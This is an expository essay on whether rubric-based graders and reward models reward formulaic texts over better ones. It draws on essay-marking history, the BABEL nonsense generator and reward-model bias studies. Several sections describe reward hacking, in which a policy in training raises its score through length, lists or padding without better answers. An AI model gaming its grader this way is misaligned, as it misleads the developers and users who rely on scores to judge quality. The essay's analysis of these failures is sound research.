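# Whether Rubric-Based Graders and Reward Models Favour Formulaic Outputs over Better Ones

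## Rubrics, reward models and what counts as formulaic

A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, against which a grader scores a text. Teachers and examination boards have long marked essays this way. In recent years, developers of large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have also used rubrics, both to compare their models' answers and to train the models. Critics have long complained that rubrics may give high marks to texts that have all the expected parts but little substance, because those parts are easier to include than to do well, and this complaint now extends to rubrics for language models. Critics say much the same of reward models, the other common way to score chatbot answers, although a reward model learns from people's preferences and contains no written criteria.

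### Two kinds of grader

In education, a rubric is usually a grid that describes, for each criterion, work at several levels from weak to strong. Educators treat a yes-or-no checklist as a different tool, but research on language models has mostly dropped that distinction. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's outputs. It separates rubrics that score several qualities on a scale from "atomic" ones, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. The difference matters for the complaint about formulaic outputs because a yes-or-no criterion gives the grader no way to record that something is present but weak.

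Either a person or a language model can apply a rubric. A language model that does this is a model grader, also called an "LLM judge", "autorater" or "verifier" in papers. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that a model grader may pick the better of two answers or score a single answer, with or without a reference answer. Wolfe treats a rubric as a more detailed version of the grader's instructions. A rubric-free judgement is one in which the grader judges the text overall, without being given criteria.

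A reward model works differently. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, together with a record of which answer people preferred, and fit a model that gives each answer a single number. In the standard version, which Lambert (2025) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two answers fix the predicted chance that a person prefers A:

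$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that people prefer either one is 50%, and a lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 88%. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions. Anything in the text that helps predict people's choices can affect the score, whether accuracy or a bulleted list. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that reward models of this kind tend to overfit to length and formatting, and they offer rubrics partly as a remedy.

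### Scoring the parts and scoring the whole

In analytic scoring, the grader scores each criterion separately and then combines the scores. In holistic scoring, the grader gives one overall score or preference. Holistic scoring can still use a rubric, since a grader can read a list of criteria and then give a single mark.

The usual way to combine separate verdicts is a normalised weighted sum. For criteria with positive weights,

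$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and the verdict $v_i$ is 1 if the text meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps $R$ between 0 and 1, so that scores are comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty. Turning verdicts into a score by a weighted sum, normalised or not, is additive aggregation.

Gunjal and colleagues applied this formula to questions in medicine and science. A language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labelled each Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The first three labels mostly suit presence criteria, which a text meets by including, for example, a fact, disclaimer or heading. Pitfalls are absence criteria, which a text meets by avoiding faults such as errors or padding. Gunjal and colleagues word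 them positively ("avoids misinformation") so every weight stays positive. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the other common form, in which faults carry negative weights and the total is limited to between 0 and 1.

In either form, a text can fail an important criterion and make up the lost score by meeting easy ones. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of an answer that gets the capital of France wrong but still outscores the correct answer because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a holistic alternative, in which the grader saw the same criteria with their labels and gave the whole answer one rating from 1 to 10.

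### What "formulaic" means

A text is formulaic when it follows a pattern that would fit many prompts with little change. A rough test is to keep the structure, change the nouns and see whether the result could answer a different question. Wiley (2000), in *The Popularity of Formulaic Writing (and Why We Need to Resist)*, describes the classic example from American schools, the Jane Schaffer method. In this method, a body paragraph has eight sentences and at least 100 words, with two sentences of commentary for every "concrete detail". Students check their drafts against a rubric by counting. Wiley, following the teacher and author Bruce Pirie, worries that a form fitting almost any idea teaches students that structure has nothing to do with ideas.

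Researchers can measure the same thing in phrases. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compares machine-written English with a human reference corpus. The string "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words in the machine text and never in the human text. It comes mainly from instruction-tuned models and is rare or absent in others. *Antislop* (2025) profiles the verbal habits of individual models and counts a pattern only if it appears independently in responses to at least three prompts.

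These phrase counts also show how formulaic writing differs from typical writing. Language models often write "a testament to the", a phrase people rarely use. A condolence letter, on the other hand, may consist entirely of common phrases and still suit only its recipient.

Length is a separate issue from formulaic writing. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people with backgrounds in writing, journalism, linguistics, philosophy and language technology what makes a text "slop", or poor machine-made prose. Their scheme has separate codes for wordiness, thin information, irrelevance and "templatedness", meaning repeated sentence patterns. Nine of the 19 mentioned relevance and only two mentioned templates. The sample is small, but it hints that people who dislike machine prose mostly object to something other than templates. Readers also find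 it hard to agree on structure. When three professional copy-editors marked up news articles and short answers, their agreement on a chance-corrected scale, where 1 is perfect, was 0.55 for thin information and 0.15 for structure, which covers repetition and templates together.

A five-paragraph essay can be formulaic and still argue well. The form prescribes an introduction with a thesis, three paragraphs of one point each, and a conclusion. Quentin Vieregge, who teaches English at a two-year college in Wisconsin, defends it as a starting point in LibreTexts' *The Five-Paragraph Essay is Rhetorically Sound*. He cites Gerald Graff and Cathy Birkenstein, whose textbook rests on the claim that skilled writers use templates all the time. (They do not extend the defence to the five-paragraph essay, which in their view lacks the back-and-forth with other people's arguments that makes a template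 useful.) Suppose a student fills the plan with three independent reasons and good evidence for each. The essay's arrangement is formulaic, since the same plan would work for another topic, but its evidence is specific to this one, and an examiner who marks it highly has made no mistake. The complaint therefore has to be that formulaic texts outscore better ones, which high marks for a formulaic text don't show on their own.

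An emergency dispatcher who takes a call about a cardiac arrest follows a protocol, asking the same questions in the same order every time and giving the same instructions in nearly the same words. This language is highly formulaic, and originality would be a defect. Doing the job well is mostly a matter of following the script, but the dispatcher also has to choose the right script and listen to the replies. A dispatcher who asks whether the patient is breathing and moves on without waiting for an answer has completed that item without getting the information it was meant to collect.

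That last failure is surface compliance, which means showing the features a criterion names without achieving what the criterion is for. A teacher in ASCD's *Beyond the Five Paragraph Essay* describes it in a set of student essays: "Organization was evident, but thinking was not." Surface compliance and formula often occur together, since a ready-made pattern is the easiest way to show the features, but either can occur without the other. A dispatcher who follows the script attentively is formulaic without surface compliance. Surface compliance without a formula can be as simple as citing one unread book to satisfy "refers to a source".

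### Two essays on a library

In an invented example, the prompt asks whether a town library should open on Sundays, and the rubric gives one point each for a thesis, three reasons, a counterargument and a conclusion.

Essay P says that the library should open. It gives convenience, education and community as its reasons, with a sentence on each, notes that some people may worry about the cost, and concludes that the benefits are clear. Essay Q makes the same claim and gives one reason, which is that most of the town's working adults are at work whenever the library is open, so they pay for a library they cannot use. It then addresses the cost by showing that dropping the nearly empty Tuesday morning shift would pay for opening on Sunday afternoon, and ends without a summary.

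| Criterion | Essay P | Essay Q |
|---|---|---|
| States a thesis | 1 | 1 |
| Gives three reasons | 1 | 0 |
| Includes a counterargument | 1 | 1 |
| Has a conclusion | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 4/4 | 2/4 |

With equal weights, $R$ is 1.0 for P and 0.5 for Q. Most readers deciding whether to open the library would presumably choose Q. P is also the formulaic one, because almost all of its sentences would still work if "swimming pool" replaced "library".

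Every verdict in the table is correct, including the credit for a weak counterargument, because the criterion only required a counterargument to be present. If that line were changed to "answers the strongest objection", P would drop to 3 and Q would stay at 2. If the second line were also changed, to "gives reasons sufficient to establish the thesis", Q would win by 3 to 2. This suggests that the problem is the wording of the rubric rather than scoring by criteria. But the case is invented, and deciding whether reasons are "sufficient to establish the thesis" takes almost the same judgement as giving an overall mark. The original rubric is also defensible if the assignment was to practise giving three reasons, which Q did not do.

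### Preferring a text and producing one

The library example is about grading two existing texts. Discussions of rubrics often confuse this with the separate question of what a writer will produce when rewarded by the same grader.

The Schaffer method shows how one leads to the other. According to Wiley, Schaffer arrived at the two-to-one ratio by counting words in hundreds of essays over a decade and finding that the ones with high grades had it. This may well have described those essays accurately, since writers with something to say about a quotation tend to say it at some length. But once the ratio became a target, students could hit it with two empty sentences, so it carried less information about whether they had anything to say.

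Language models go through a faster version of this in reinforcement learning. In Gunjal and colleagues' set-up, the policy (the language model in training) writes 16 answers to a prompt, a model grader scores each one, and an update makes higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over thousands of prompts. Nothing in the loop checks why a score was high. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it stands for does not.

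A grader's record on existing texts is an imperfect guide to its effect in training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested over 100 reward models, mostly on picking the one right answer out of four. Accuracy on the test correlated closely with success in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes several answers and the reward model keeps the top one. Accuracy was also a useful signal for reinforcement learning, but it did not guarantee good results, which could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, yet can train a worse policy than a less accurate one does. This is possible because training depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order, and accuracy measures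 only the order.

A grader's performance on existing texts may not predict its effect in training. A grader that favours headings may do no harm if the policy rarely writes them. Even one that ranks ordinary human essays almost perfectly may fail on the strange texts a policy finds after a million attempts.

### The charge as an argument

Put as an argument, the charge against rubric graders and reward models has four premises:

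1. Scores rest on features that accompany quality but can occur without it.
2. Graders credit those features even when the substance is missing.
3. The features are cheaper to produce than the substance, so optimisation supplies them.
4. Competent readers who judge the whole text would rank the texts differently.

The first, second and fourth together would show that graders prefer formulaic texts to better ones. The further claim that writers and policies learn to produce formulaic texts requires the third.

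The first premise is the easiest to support, and it proves the least. A correlation between scores and length, for example, would show that longer texts tend to score higher, which is harmless as long as they are also better. Testing the premise requires a collection of texts in which a feature such as length varies independently of quality.

The natural way to test the second is to compare the scores of a good answer and a copy that keeps the headings and signposts but not the substance. If the score doesn't fall, the grader may have misapplied a sound criterion, or it may have correctly applied one that is too easy to meet, as with Essay P. A better grader would fix only the first problem.

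The third premise concerns how hard form is to produce compared with substance, which depends on the writer. For a struggling fifteen-year-old, the form is much easier than the thought. Several teachers told Wiley that weak writers improved quickly under the Schaffer method, and he grants that learning what an essay looks like is a real gain. A strong language model may produce a correct answer about as easily as a well-arranged one, in which case optimisation could supply both. Gunjal and colleagues have some evidence for this. Their best rubric-trained policy beat a policy trained on plain 1-to-10 ratings by up to 7% in relative terms on multiple-choice science questions, where headings and disclaimers don't improve the score. That policy was trained on the holistic version of the rubric score, so the result is weaker evidence about weighted sums. To test the premise properly, researchers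 would need to track both the score and an independent measure of quality during training.

The fourth premise uses the word "better", so supporting it requires readers who compare whole texts without seeing the rubric or the scores, and who agree with one another. In the study by Shaib and colleagues, the three copy-editors agreed little better than chance on which texts were slop overall, though they often highlighted the same passages as faulty. If readers disagree among themselves as much as they disagree with a grader, there is no settled ranking to show that the grader is wrong.

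## How human examiners mark by parts and by overall impression

Examination boards faced disagreement among readers long before language models existed. In Britain in the 1930s, between 400,000 and 500,000 children a year sat the "11-Plus", an entrance examination for secondary school, and a child's place could depend on which teacher marked the essay. To reduce this disagreement, researchers considered having examiners mark each essay in parts, so that they all looked at the same things, or having several examiners judge the essay as a whole and combining their marks.

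Haswell and Elliot (2019) describe both methods in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, an annotated bibliography of the early research. Under an analytic scheme from about 1934, teachers gave separate marks for ideas, vocabulary, grammar and punctuation, sentence structure, spelling and handwriting, then weighted and added them. For impression marking, teachers read the essay and gave it a single mark out of 100 without a scheme, and the researchers added the marks of two or more teachers.

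At the University of Chicago in the 1940s, the examiner Paul Diederich had holistic markers agree on the criteria they would use and compare their marks on four or five practice papers. Two readers then independently gave each essay an overall mark and reread it together if they disagreed. He expected them to disagree on about one paper in ten or twelve.

Examiners first adopted analytic marking to make scores more consistent. Universities adopted it later and for more reasons. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, dates their steady move from holistic to analytic grading to the mid-1990s. Supporters of analytic grading argued that students should know the criteria before they start writing, that a common template is fairer, and that separate marks give students feedback they can use. Holistic marking is faster, and many examiners trust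 it more. Stephen Wiseman, who ran the 11-Plus in Devon in the late 1940s, thought impression marking was useful for selecting pupils and analytic marking for teaching them.

### Which method is more reliable

The early comparisons disagree, and most have design flaws. In the 1934 experiment by Philip Hartog, Edmond Rhodes and Cyril Burt, ten experienced teachers marked 75 essays by impression and then another 75, judged equal in quality, by the analytic scheme. The impression marks covered a wider range, and the analytic marks were more lenient. B. M. D. Cast (1939) gave 40 schoolgirls' compositions to 12 teachers and found analytic marking best at telling the candidates apart, with general impression almost as good. But each teacher used their usual method, and only three marked purely by analysis, so the small difference may have come from the teachers rather than the methods.

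Wiseman (1949) reached the opposite conclusion in Devon, where four teachers had independently given each essay a quick mark on a 13-point scale. He called himself a "confirmed 'general impressionist'", partly because the essay that was obviously the best did not come out on top when he marked analytically. In the United States, Ann Coward (1950) had readers score 100 Foreign Service examinations both holistically and analytically. She told the holistic readers to use all ten points of the scale and to put few papers at either end, but gave the analytic readers no such rule. Haswell and Elliot point out that the correlations between the two methods may therefore reflect the instructions.

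The number of readers and essays seems to matter more than the marking method. Douglas Finlayson (1951) studied impression marks for essays by 197 Edinburgh schoolchildren. He estimated that one marker's first and second marks for the same essays would correlate at 0.69, where 1 is perfect, and that the pooled marks of four markers would reach 0.94. After allowing for day-to-day variation in the children's writing, he estimated the overall reliability of three examiners at 0.79 with one essay per child and 0.88 with two.

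Scores still varied between markers and between tasks when markers used a weighted scale. C. C. Anderson (1960) had three markers score eight essays from each of 55 students on a scale that weighted thought, style and sentence structure. The markers gave discrepant scores to 78% of the students, and 71% of the students scored differently from one task to another.

A later review by Jonsson and Svingby, which *What Is a Rubric?* quotes, concludes that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, specific to the topic, and accompanied by sample answers or training for raters. Some criteria, however, are harder to score consistently than others. In *Toward the instructional utility of large-scale writing assessment*, Gearhart, Herman and colleagues (1994) tested a new rubric for children's stories and found that two raters were enough for some scales, but three other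 scales would have needed up to four raters.

None of this settles which method identifies the better essay. A grader who simply counted words would be perfectly reliable.

### Halo and order effects

The halo effect occurs when one impression influences a marker's other judgements. A marker who enjoys an essay's opening may score its evidence too highly. Sadler applies the term to the influence of what markers know about the student, such as a reputation for hard work, but an impression of the text can have the same effect.

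In analytic marking, the overall impression can determine the scores for the parts. According to Braddock, Lloyd-Jones and Schoer (1963), whom Sadler quotes, beginners often decide on a total from their general impression and then divide the points among the categories. Sadler learned from conversations with academics that when the total does not match experienced markers' view of the work, they commonly adjust the criterion scores until it does. The completed grid then appears to have produced the grade, although the marker set or adjusted the scores to match it.

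The order of marking can also affect scores. Markers tend to be harsher on a mediocre essay after a run of strong ones and more generous after a run of weak ones. They can also drift towards leniency or severity as they work through a large pile. Sadler reports that, within a single rubric, the criteria scored early may account for nearly everything notable about the work, leaving little for the later ones to measure. He does not say how large these effects are. Researchers have mostly documented them in holistic marking, but he sees little reason to expect that the smaller judgements of analytic marking would be immune.

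The halo effect could raise or lower a formulaic essay's scores. A marker who finds the formulaic library essay dull may give it low scores on every criterion, including for a counterargument it plainly contains, and the better essay would then win despite the rubric. But a marker whose first impression comes from clean spelling and tidy paragraphs may score the essay's ideas higher than they deserve.

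### The case against preset criteria

Mabry (1999), in *Writing to the Rubric*, concedes that standardised writing assessment makes scoring more reliable and results easier to compare and rank, but she objects to the incentives it creates. If test results carry consequences, teachers will teach what the rubric lists, and if the rubric leaves out much of what makes writing good, students can follow it and score well with empty essays. ASCD's *The Negative Impact of Testing Writing Skills* cites Mabry among its evidence that high-stakes testing harms the teaching of reading and writing, but that claim also covers multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from rubrics. Newkirk (2000) similarly complained in an opinion piece that state tests were pulling teachers towards "mechanical instruction in writing".

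*Assessment as learning?* (Torrance, 2007) draws on data from academic and vocational courses in British schools and colleges, workplace training, and adult education. Torrance reports that clear criteria encouraged teachers to rely on coaching, practice and feedback to raise achievement, but also encouraged students to treat the criteria as the goal. In his phrase, "criteria compliance" came to replace learning. The argument assumes that people can meet the criteria without learning the subject, and that under pressure they will put the criteria first. His data on how people taught and studied support the idea that writers adapt to a score, but do not show that examiners ranked empty work above better work.

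Sadler makes the most detailed case, and it concerns the marking itself. He argues that analytic and holistic marking would give many works different grades even if no marker ever made a mistake, and that the holistic grade would be closer to the truth. He has four main reasons:

- Any list of criteria is a sample. Published rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, while Sadler had earlier collected more than 50 from published lists, and even those were not exhaustive.
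- Criteria that look distinct on paper overlap once a marker applies them, and some qualities that experts recognise are hard or impossible to put into words.
- A weighted sum rewards good presentation even in an essay that barely addresses the question, where Sadler thinks it should count for nothing.
- Qualities affect one another. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and a simple sum ignores all of them.

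Sadler also proposes a demanding test for a list of criteria. The list is adequate only if nobody can find or write an outstanding work that falls short on some of the criteria, or a work that is strong on all of them and still not good. The formulaic library essay would make its rubric fail this test.

The case against analytic marking rests mainly on reasoning. Sadler's observations come from talking to academics, and he says that the existence of discrepancies matters, not how often each kind occurs. Their existence shows that analytic marking is imperfect, but someone would have to count them to know whether a typical rubric puts essays in the wrong order. Sadler also accepts that no independent measure of a work's true grade exists. When he or Wiseman says that the analytic method missed the best essay, "best" means the essay that an experienced reader preferred overall, so the argument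 will not persuade anyone who distrusts such readers.

### The reply from the research on rubrics

In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) compared the criticisms in 93 excerpts from 27 publications with the available research. With few exceptions, they found that the evidence for the criticisms was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience, and some had a narrow idea of rubrics, often assuming that teachers use them only to award final grades. Campbell and Bokhove, in *Revitalising rubrics*, group replies to such criticisms under five headings.

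Panadero and Jonsson respond to the criticism that rubrics standardise writing and narrow the curriculum by blaming high stakes, and say the problem shrinks when teachers use rubrics to guide work in progress. They say the literature tends to contradict the concern about criteria compliance, showing instead that students use rubrics to understand what teachers expect, manage their own learning and improve their work. Some critics say that handing out a rubric achieves nothing without trained teachers, but there is some evidence that even simple uses help. The objection that criteria are incomplete and cannot capture quality comes mostly from Sadler, whose evidence Panadero and Jonsson consider mainly anecdotal. They say the complaint that general criteria ignore context lacks empirical support, and that the right rubric depends on its purpose. A national examination may need general criteria,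 while a classroom rubric can fit the task.

The reply is convincing about classrooms. *The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write*, an experiment with eighth-grade pupils, gives it modest support. Compared with a control group, pupils who received rubrics tended to name more of the criteria that teachers used to evaluate their writing, but their average scores were clearly higher on only one of three essays.

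The reply is weaker when the score is all that matters. Even if high stakes are to blame, rubrics and high stakes together can distort writing, and a language model in training is always subject to both. Panadero and Jonsson also answer Sadler with research in which markers tended to reach an overall judgement first and turn to the criteria afterwards, but Sadler described something very similar himself. If markers do work this way, human rubric scores are often overall impressions divided into parts, and studies of teachers may reveal little about a grader that does check each criterion and add up the results.

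### Essay length and the nonsense generator

Computer programs were an early example of graders that mark by parts. In the 2000s, the American testing company ETS used a program called e-rater, which measured features of an essay's grammar, vocabulary and organisation and weighted them to predict human readers' marks. Such a program can judge an essay's quality only as well as those features indicate it.

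Les Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attacked that link for years, starting with human markers. Human readers had holistically marked the sample essays released for the new SAT, the American college entrance test. After studying them, Perelman said in 2005 that a grader who looked only at length would have given the right mark more than 90% of the time. However, the College Board had chosen many of the samples to illustrate particular marks, which may have exaggerated the pattern. Length may also be a reasonable sign of quality in a 25-minute test.

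In 2014 Perelman and a group of students from MIT and Harvard built the BABEL generator to show what happens when an essay has the features but no substance. A user typed up to three keywords, and the program produced paragraphs of grammatical but meaningless sentences full of rare words. Automated scorers gave these essays high marks, and an ETS practice service for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, gave some the top score of 6.

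ETS had two answers. In the real GRE, a human also read each essay, so a nonsense essay would have had to fool a human reader too. And in 2018 Aoife Cahill, Martin Chodorow and Michael Flor described a filter for e-rater that could reliably tell BABEL essays from genuine ones. The filter dealt with the generator, which candidates could not have used in the examination hall. It did less to address Perelman's broader complaint, because a filter trained to recognise nonsense would not necessarily flag a coherent essay with little content. Programs such as e-rater measured surface features and could not follow an argument, so their failures are weak evidence of how today's language models grade.

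### A Korean rubric, criterion by criterion

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) shows where the points in human readers' rubric scores come from, using 30 Korean argumentative essays. Students wrote six, and four language models (GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1) wrote six each. The essays were divided equally among elementary, middle and high school levels, and the models' prompts specified the level. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored every essay on 16 criteria worth 100 points: 40 for content, 10 for organisation and 50 for expression.

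The models averaged 71.79 points and the students 53.44, a gap of 18.35. All three readers put the student average below that of every model. Among essays at the same school level, the model's essay beat the student's in 47 of 48 pairings. The gap was 24.75 points at elementary level and 8.63 at high school level. Ten of the criteria, including all those with the largest differences, show how the total came about:

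| Criterion | Maximum | Students | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraph structure | 5 | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction | 10 | 7.00 | 9.15 | +2.15 |
| Enough evidence | 5 | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
| Depth of evidence | 5 | 1.61 | 3.39 | +1.78 |
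| Counterargument | 5 | 1.56 | 2.96 | +1.40 |
| Creative wording | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |

(Park and Han calculated the differences before rounding.)

Spelling and register together account for 8.19 points, or 44.7%, of the gap. The models received the maximum in all 72 of their spelling ratings and in 70 of their 72 register ratings. The spelling criterion gives full marks to any essay with errors in fewer than 1% of its words, and the register criterion offers only 0 or 5, so a writer who avoids mistakes gets 15 points even if the essay says nothing interesting.

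The rest of the table makes this result less clear evidence against rubrics. Without spelling and register, the models would still lead by about 10 points. They scored higher on every content criterion except creativity, including the relevance, amount and depth of evidence. The heavy weight on expression doesn't explain the result either, since giving all 16 criteria equal weight widens the gap to about 21 points. The models may have argued better than the schoolchildren, a third of whom were in elementary school. The counterargument scores do suggest a formula. The rubric gives 3 points for introducing a counterargument and 5 for dealing with it in depth, and the models averaged 2.96. Because the rubric has separate levels for these, the models didn't get full marks for following the formula.

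Students did best on the qualities that formulaic writing is supposed to lack. Readers found creative content in 8 of 18 ratings of student essays and in only 10 of 72 ratings of model essays. On average they also preferred the students' phrasing, but individual readers disagreed. One rated every model's Korean as more natural than the students', while another gave the students 4.17 out of 5 and no model more than 0.83. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of the three readers' combined scores was 0.82 for the total but only 0.41 for creative content, 0.36 for creative wording and 0.23 for natural phrasing. Giving creativity more weight would therefore make the score depend more on who was reading.

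The readers also gave the models' essays perfect marks for spelling and almost none for creativity, a gap that a strong halo effect would have prevented. But a reader who suspected that a machine had written an essay might have marked it down for creativity for that reason alone. The readers did not see the labels for the 30 essays they scored, though they recorded a guess about the source of each one as they went. They had helped to write the rubric after guessing who wrote an earlier set of essays and then learning the answers.

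The sample had only six student essays, two at each level, so the figures don't describe students in general. The rubric was new and unvalidated, and readers applied it unchanged to elementary and high school work. The readers also didn't rank the essays by overall quality, so nobody knows whether they would have preferred the student essays if they had judged without the rubric.

### Whether overall marking escapes the problem

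Wiseman and Sadler value holistic marking because it lets an examiner ignore a missing conclusion or refuse to reward a pointless one. But judging essays as wholes may not avoid the trouble found in adding up criteria, because overall judgements also combine separate elements. Burt recognised in the 1930s that readers may value these elements very differently.

Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton tested this directly in a study published in 1961. They used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find which qualities lay behind the grades given by 53 readers. Haswell and Elliot list the five that emerged: ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording. The largest group, 16 readers, gave more weight to ideas. Others gave more weight to mechanics, such as punctuation and spelling, so people judging the whole essay can also have the preference for correctness seen in the Korean rubric.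 Perelman's finding about length, which may not hold beyond the released samples, also concerned holistic marks.

Holistic marking can therefore avoid the faults of a particular list of criteria and of adding up the scores, but it can hide a bias that a rubric would expose. Park and Han could trace 44.7% of the gap to spelling and register because the readers had recorded 16 separate scores. If each reader had given only one overall mark, the same preference might have gone unnoticed. Researchers could still check whether length or spelling predicted the marks, though a correlation alone would not establish a bias.

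Wiseman suggested checking the marks by following the children into grammar school and seeing how well their essay marks had predicted their performance there. Averaging the marks of more examiners can't replace this test. It reduces the effect of one examiner's bad mood or personal taste, but if most examiners are impressed by length, the average will still favour longer essays.

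## What reward models learn from human preferences

A reward model is trained on many people's choices, so it can learn to favour any feature that those people commonly prefer. It can also learn to favour features that few of them prefer, because training strengthens whatever helps predict which answer people chose, regardless of why they chose it. To tell the two apart, researchers need to compare the model's scores with people's choices on texts that differ in a single feature.

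### Training on pairs

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, is the standard formula for predicting preferences from scores. Papers usually shorten it to $P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B))$, where σ is the sigmoid function.

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a layer that converts its internal representation of a prompt and answer into one number. The model scores the chosen and the rejected answer separately, and the training program computes a loss:

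$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other answer, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points lower. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss and does the same with other pairs.

Each preference pair records which answer people preferred, but not why. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions fit the same set of choices, and that more data of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity.

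### How length gets a positive weight

A feature that nobody cares about can raise an answer's score. Suppose there are ten pairs of answers, and in each pair one answer is 100 words longer than the other. People always choose the answer that includes a crucial step. Longer answers have more room for it, so the longer answer has the step in seven pairs and the shorter one in three.

Take first a reward model that can see only length, with $r = w \times$ length in hundreds of words. The longer answer always leads by $w$, so the total loss is

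$$-7 \log \sigma(w) - 3 \log \sigma(-w)$$

The loss is 6.93 when $w = 0$ and falls to its minimum of 6.11 when $\sigma(w) = 0.7$. Training therefore gives length a positive weight, with $w$ about 0.85.

Real reward models use much more information than length, and a model that always detected the crucial step would not need length at all. But suppose the model correctly identifies the answer with the step only 80% of the time, whichever answer has it. The best-fitting weight for the detected step is then 1.39, and the weight for length is still 0.85, because length helps when detection fails. If someone pads an answer with 100 empty words, the model detects no difference in content but scores the padded copy 0.85 higher. It therefore predicts that people will prefer the padded copy 70% of the time, although the people in the example would have no reason to prefer it.

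### Testing one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in real reward models. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to have more of some feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to have less. They compared the two rewrites with each other because both would carry any side effects of rewriting. Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset, scored the pairs.

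The researchers also collected human judgements on 100 pairs for each of five features. For four of the features, three crowd-workers from the United States or Britain judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers themselves judged the pairs for vagueness, which used questions about language-technology research.

| Feature added | People preferred it | Reward models preferred it |
|---|---|---|
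| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Lists and similar structure | About the same as the models | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Agreement with the user | About 50% | Slightly less than people |
| Vagueness | Much less than the models | About 61% |

On average, the reward models and the human majority disagreed on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about half for a coin toss. Some of this disagreement comes from the human annotators. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how well the annotators agreed with each other by counting a 3–0 vote as full agreement and a 2–1 vote as two-thirds. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for agreeing with the user, while three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. The exact baseline is uncertain because annotators could also declare a tie. For these two features, the majority vote on any one pair means little. The overall shares are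 more informative, because people chose the longer answer in only a third of pairs, whereas random votes would have favoured it about half the time.

### Length

People choosing between ordinary answers tend to prefer longer ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes this bias in preference data as consistent but modest, and reports that length alone has only a limited influence. The preference disappears in the rewritten pairs, where the extra words were meant to add nothing. This matches the invented example, where length accompanied something people wanted and the reward models rewarded the length itself.

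The rewrites changed more than the length, however. In one sample, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise became a long one that mentioned "muscular fortification" and cortisol levels and recommended 30 minutes a day. People may have rejected the style more than the length.

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal and colleagues trained policies against reward models in several settings and found that much of the rise in reward came from longer outputs. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they still got most of the measured improvement over the starting model. However, other language models judged that improvement, and they may have favoured length too.

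Newer reward models can have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school maths problems, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2 at the time. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (averaging 171 words) and a padded correct answer (averaging 477 words). A model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

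The oldest model, built on a small language model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but usually picked the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several of the newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded, so a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and seem to have overcorrected.

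That result comes from maths, where an answer can be complete in a few lines. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, one of the same newer models still tended to score longer answers higher. The rank correlation between score and length was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. Some of that correlation may be justified, since longer answers to open questions are often more complete.

### Lists and other formatting

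On lists, the reward models and people both preferred the more structured version in most pairs, and they disagreed on only about one pair in eight. The training data also favoured lists. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, the list won 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat these labels as human choices, but Skywork combines several datasets, and *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on why chatbot answers lack variety, classes Skywork's annotations as "hybrid".

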